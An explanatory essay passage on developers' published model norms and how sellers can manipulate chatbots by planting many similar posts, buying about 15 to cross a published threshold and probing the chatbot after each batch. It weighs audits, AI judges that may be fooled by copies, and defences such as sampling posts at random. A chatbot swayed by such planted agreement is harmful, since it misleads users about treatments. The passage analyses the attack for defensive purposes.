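In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty, includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version also names manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. A seller who plants posts is such a third party. Mowshowitz complains that many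 of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

None of these principles covers how a model should estimate the number of people behind a set of posts, or when it should report how many separate sources it found. A developer could add a norm that outsiders could test: whenever an answer relies on agreement, the model should state how many separate sources it traced that agreement to and what it couldn't trace.

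Testing matters because the published norms describe intended behavior. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit that turns a developer's published statements into test questions and has AI models, including the developer's own, judge the answers. The audit can check only what the developer has written down. The judges would also need checking, since a model that mistakes copies of a claim for independent confirmation may approve an answer that makes the same mistake.

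### Would a published rule become a target?

People who plant posts can also read published norms. If a developer announced that its chatbot recommends a supplement once 15 differently worded posts support it, a seller could buy them for about $150. Keeping the number secret would not help for long, because the seller could add a few posts at a time and ask the chatbot the same question after each batch.

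Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they note that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly. The rule in the example of the 15 posts is an exception because it counts posts, which the seller can buy. If the published rule were instead never to suggest replacing prescribed treatment on the strength of posts alone, however many there are, the seller would need better evidence, such as a trial. A seller can fund a biased trial, but that costs far more than a few hundred comments, and named researchers would be accountable for it. The drawback is that the chatbot would also not suggest the replacement in the rare case where the posts were right and no trial existed.

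A rule can also be public while its inputs stay unpredictable. X publishes the code for Community Notes, for example, but an attacker can't learn from it which contributors X will ask to rate a note. A chatbot could likewise read a random selection of posts instead of the top results. It would have to draw from a much larger pool, not just vary its search terms, because different searches often return the same few pages. The seller's forty posts would then be mixed in with anything else people had written about the supplement, though for a new product there may be nothing else.
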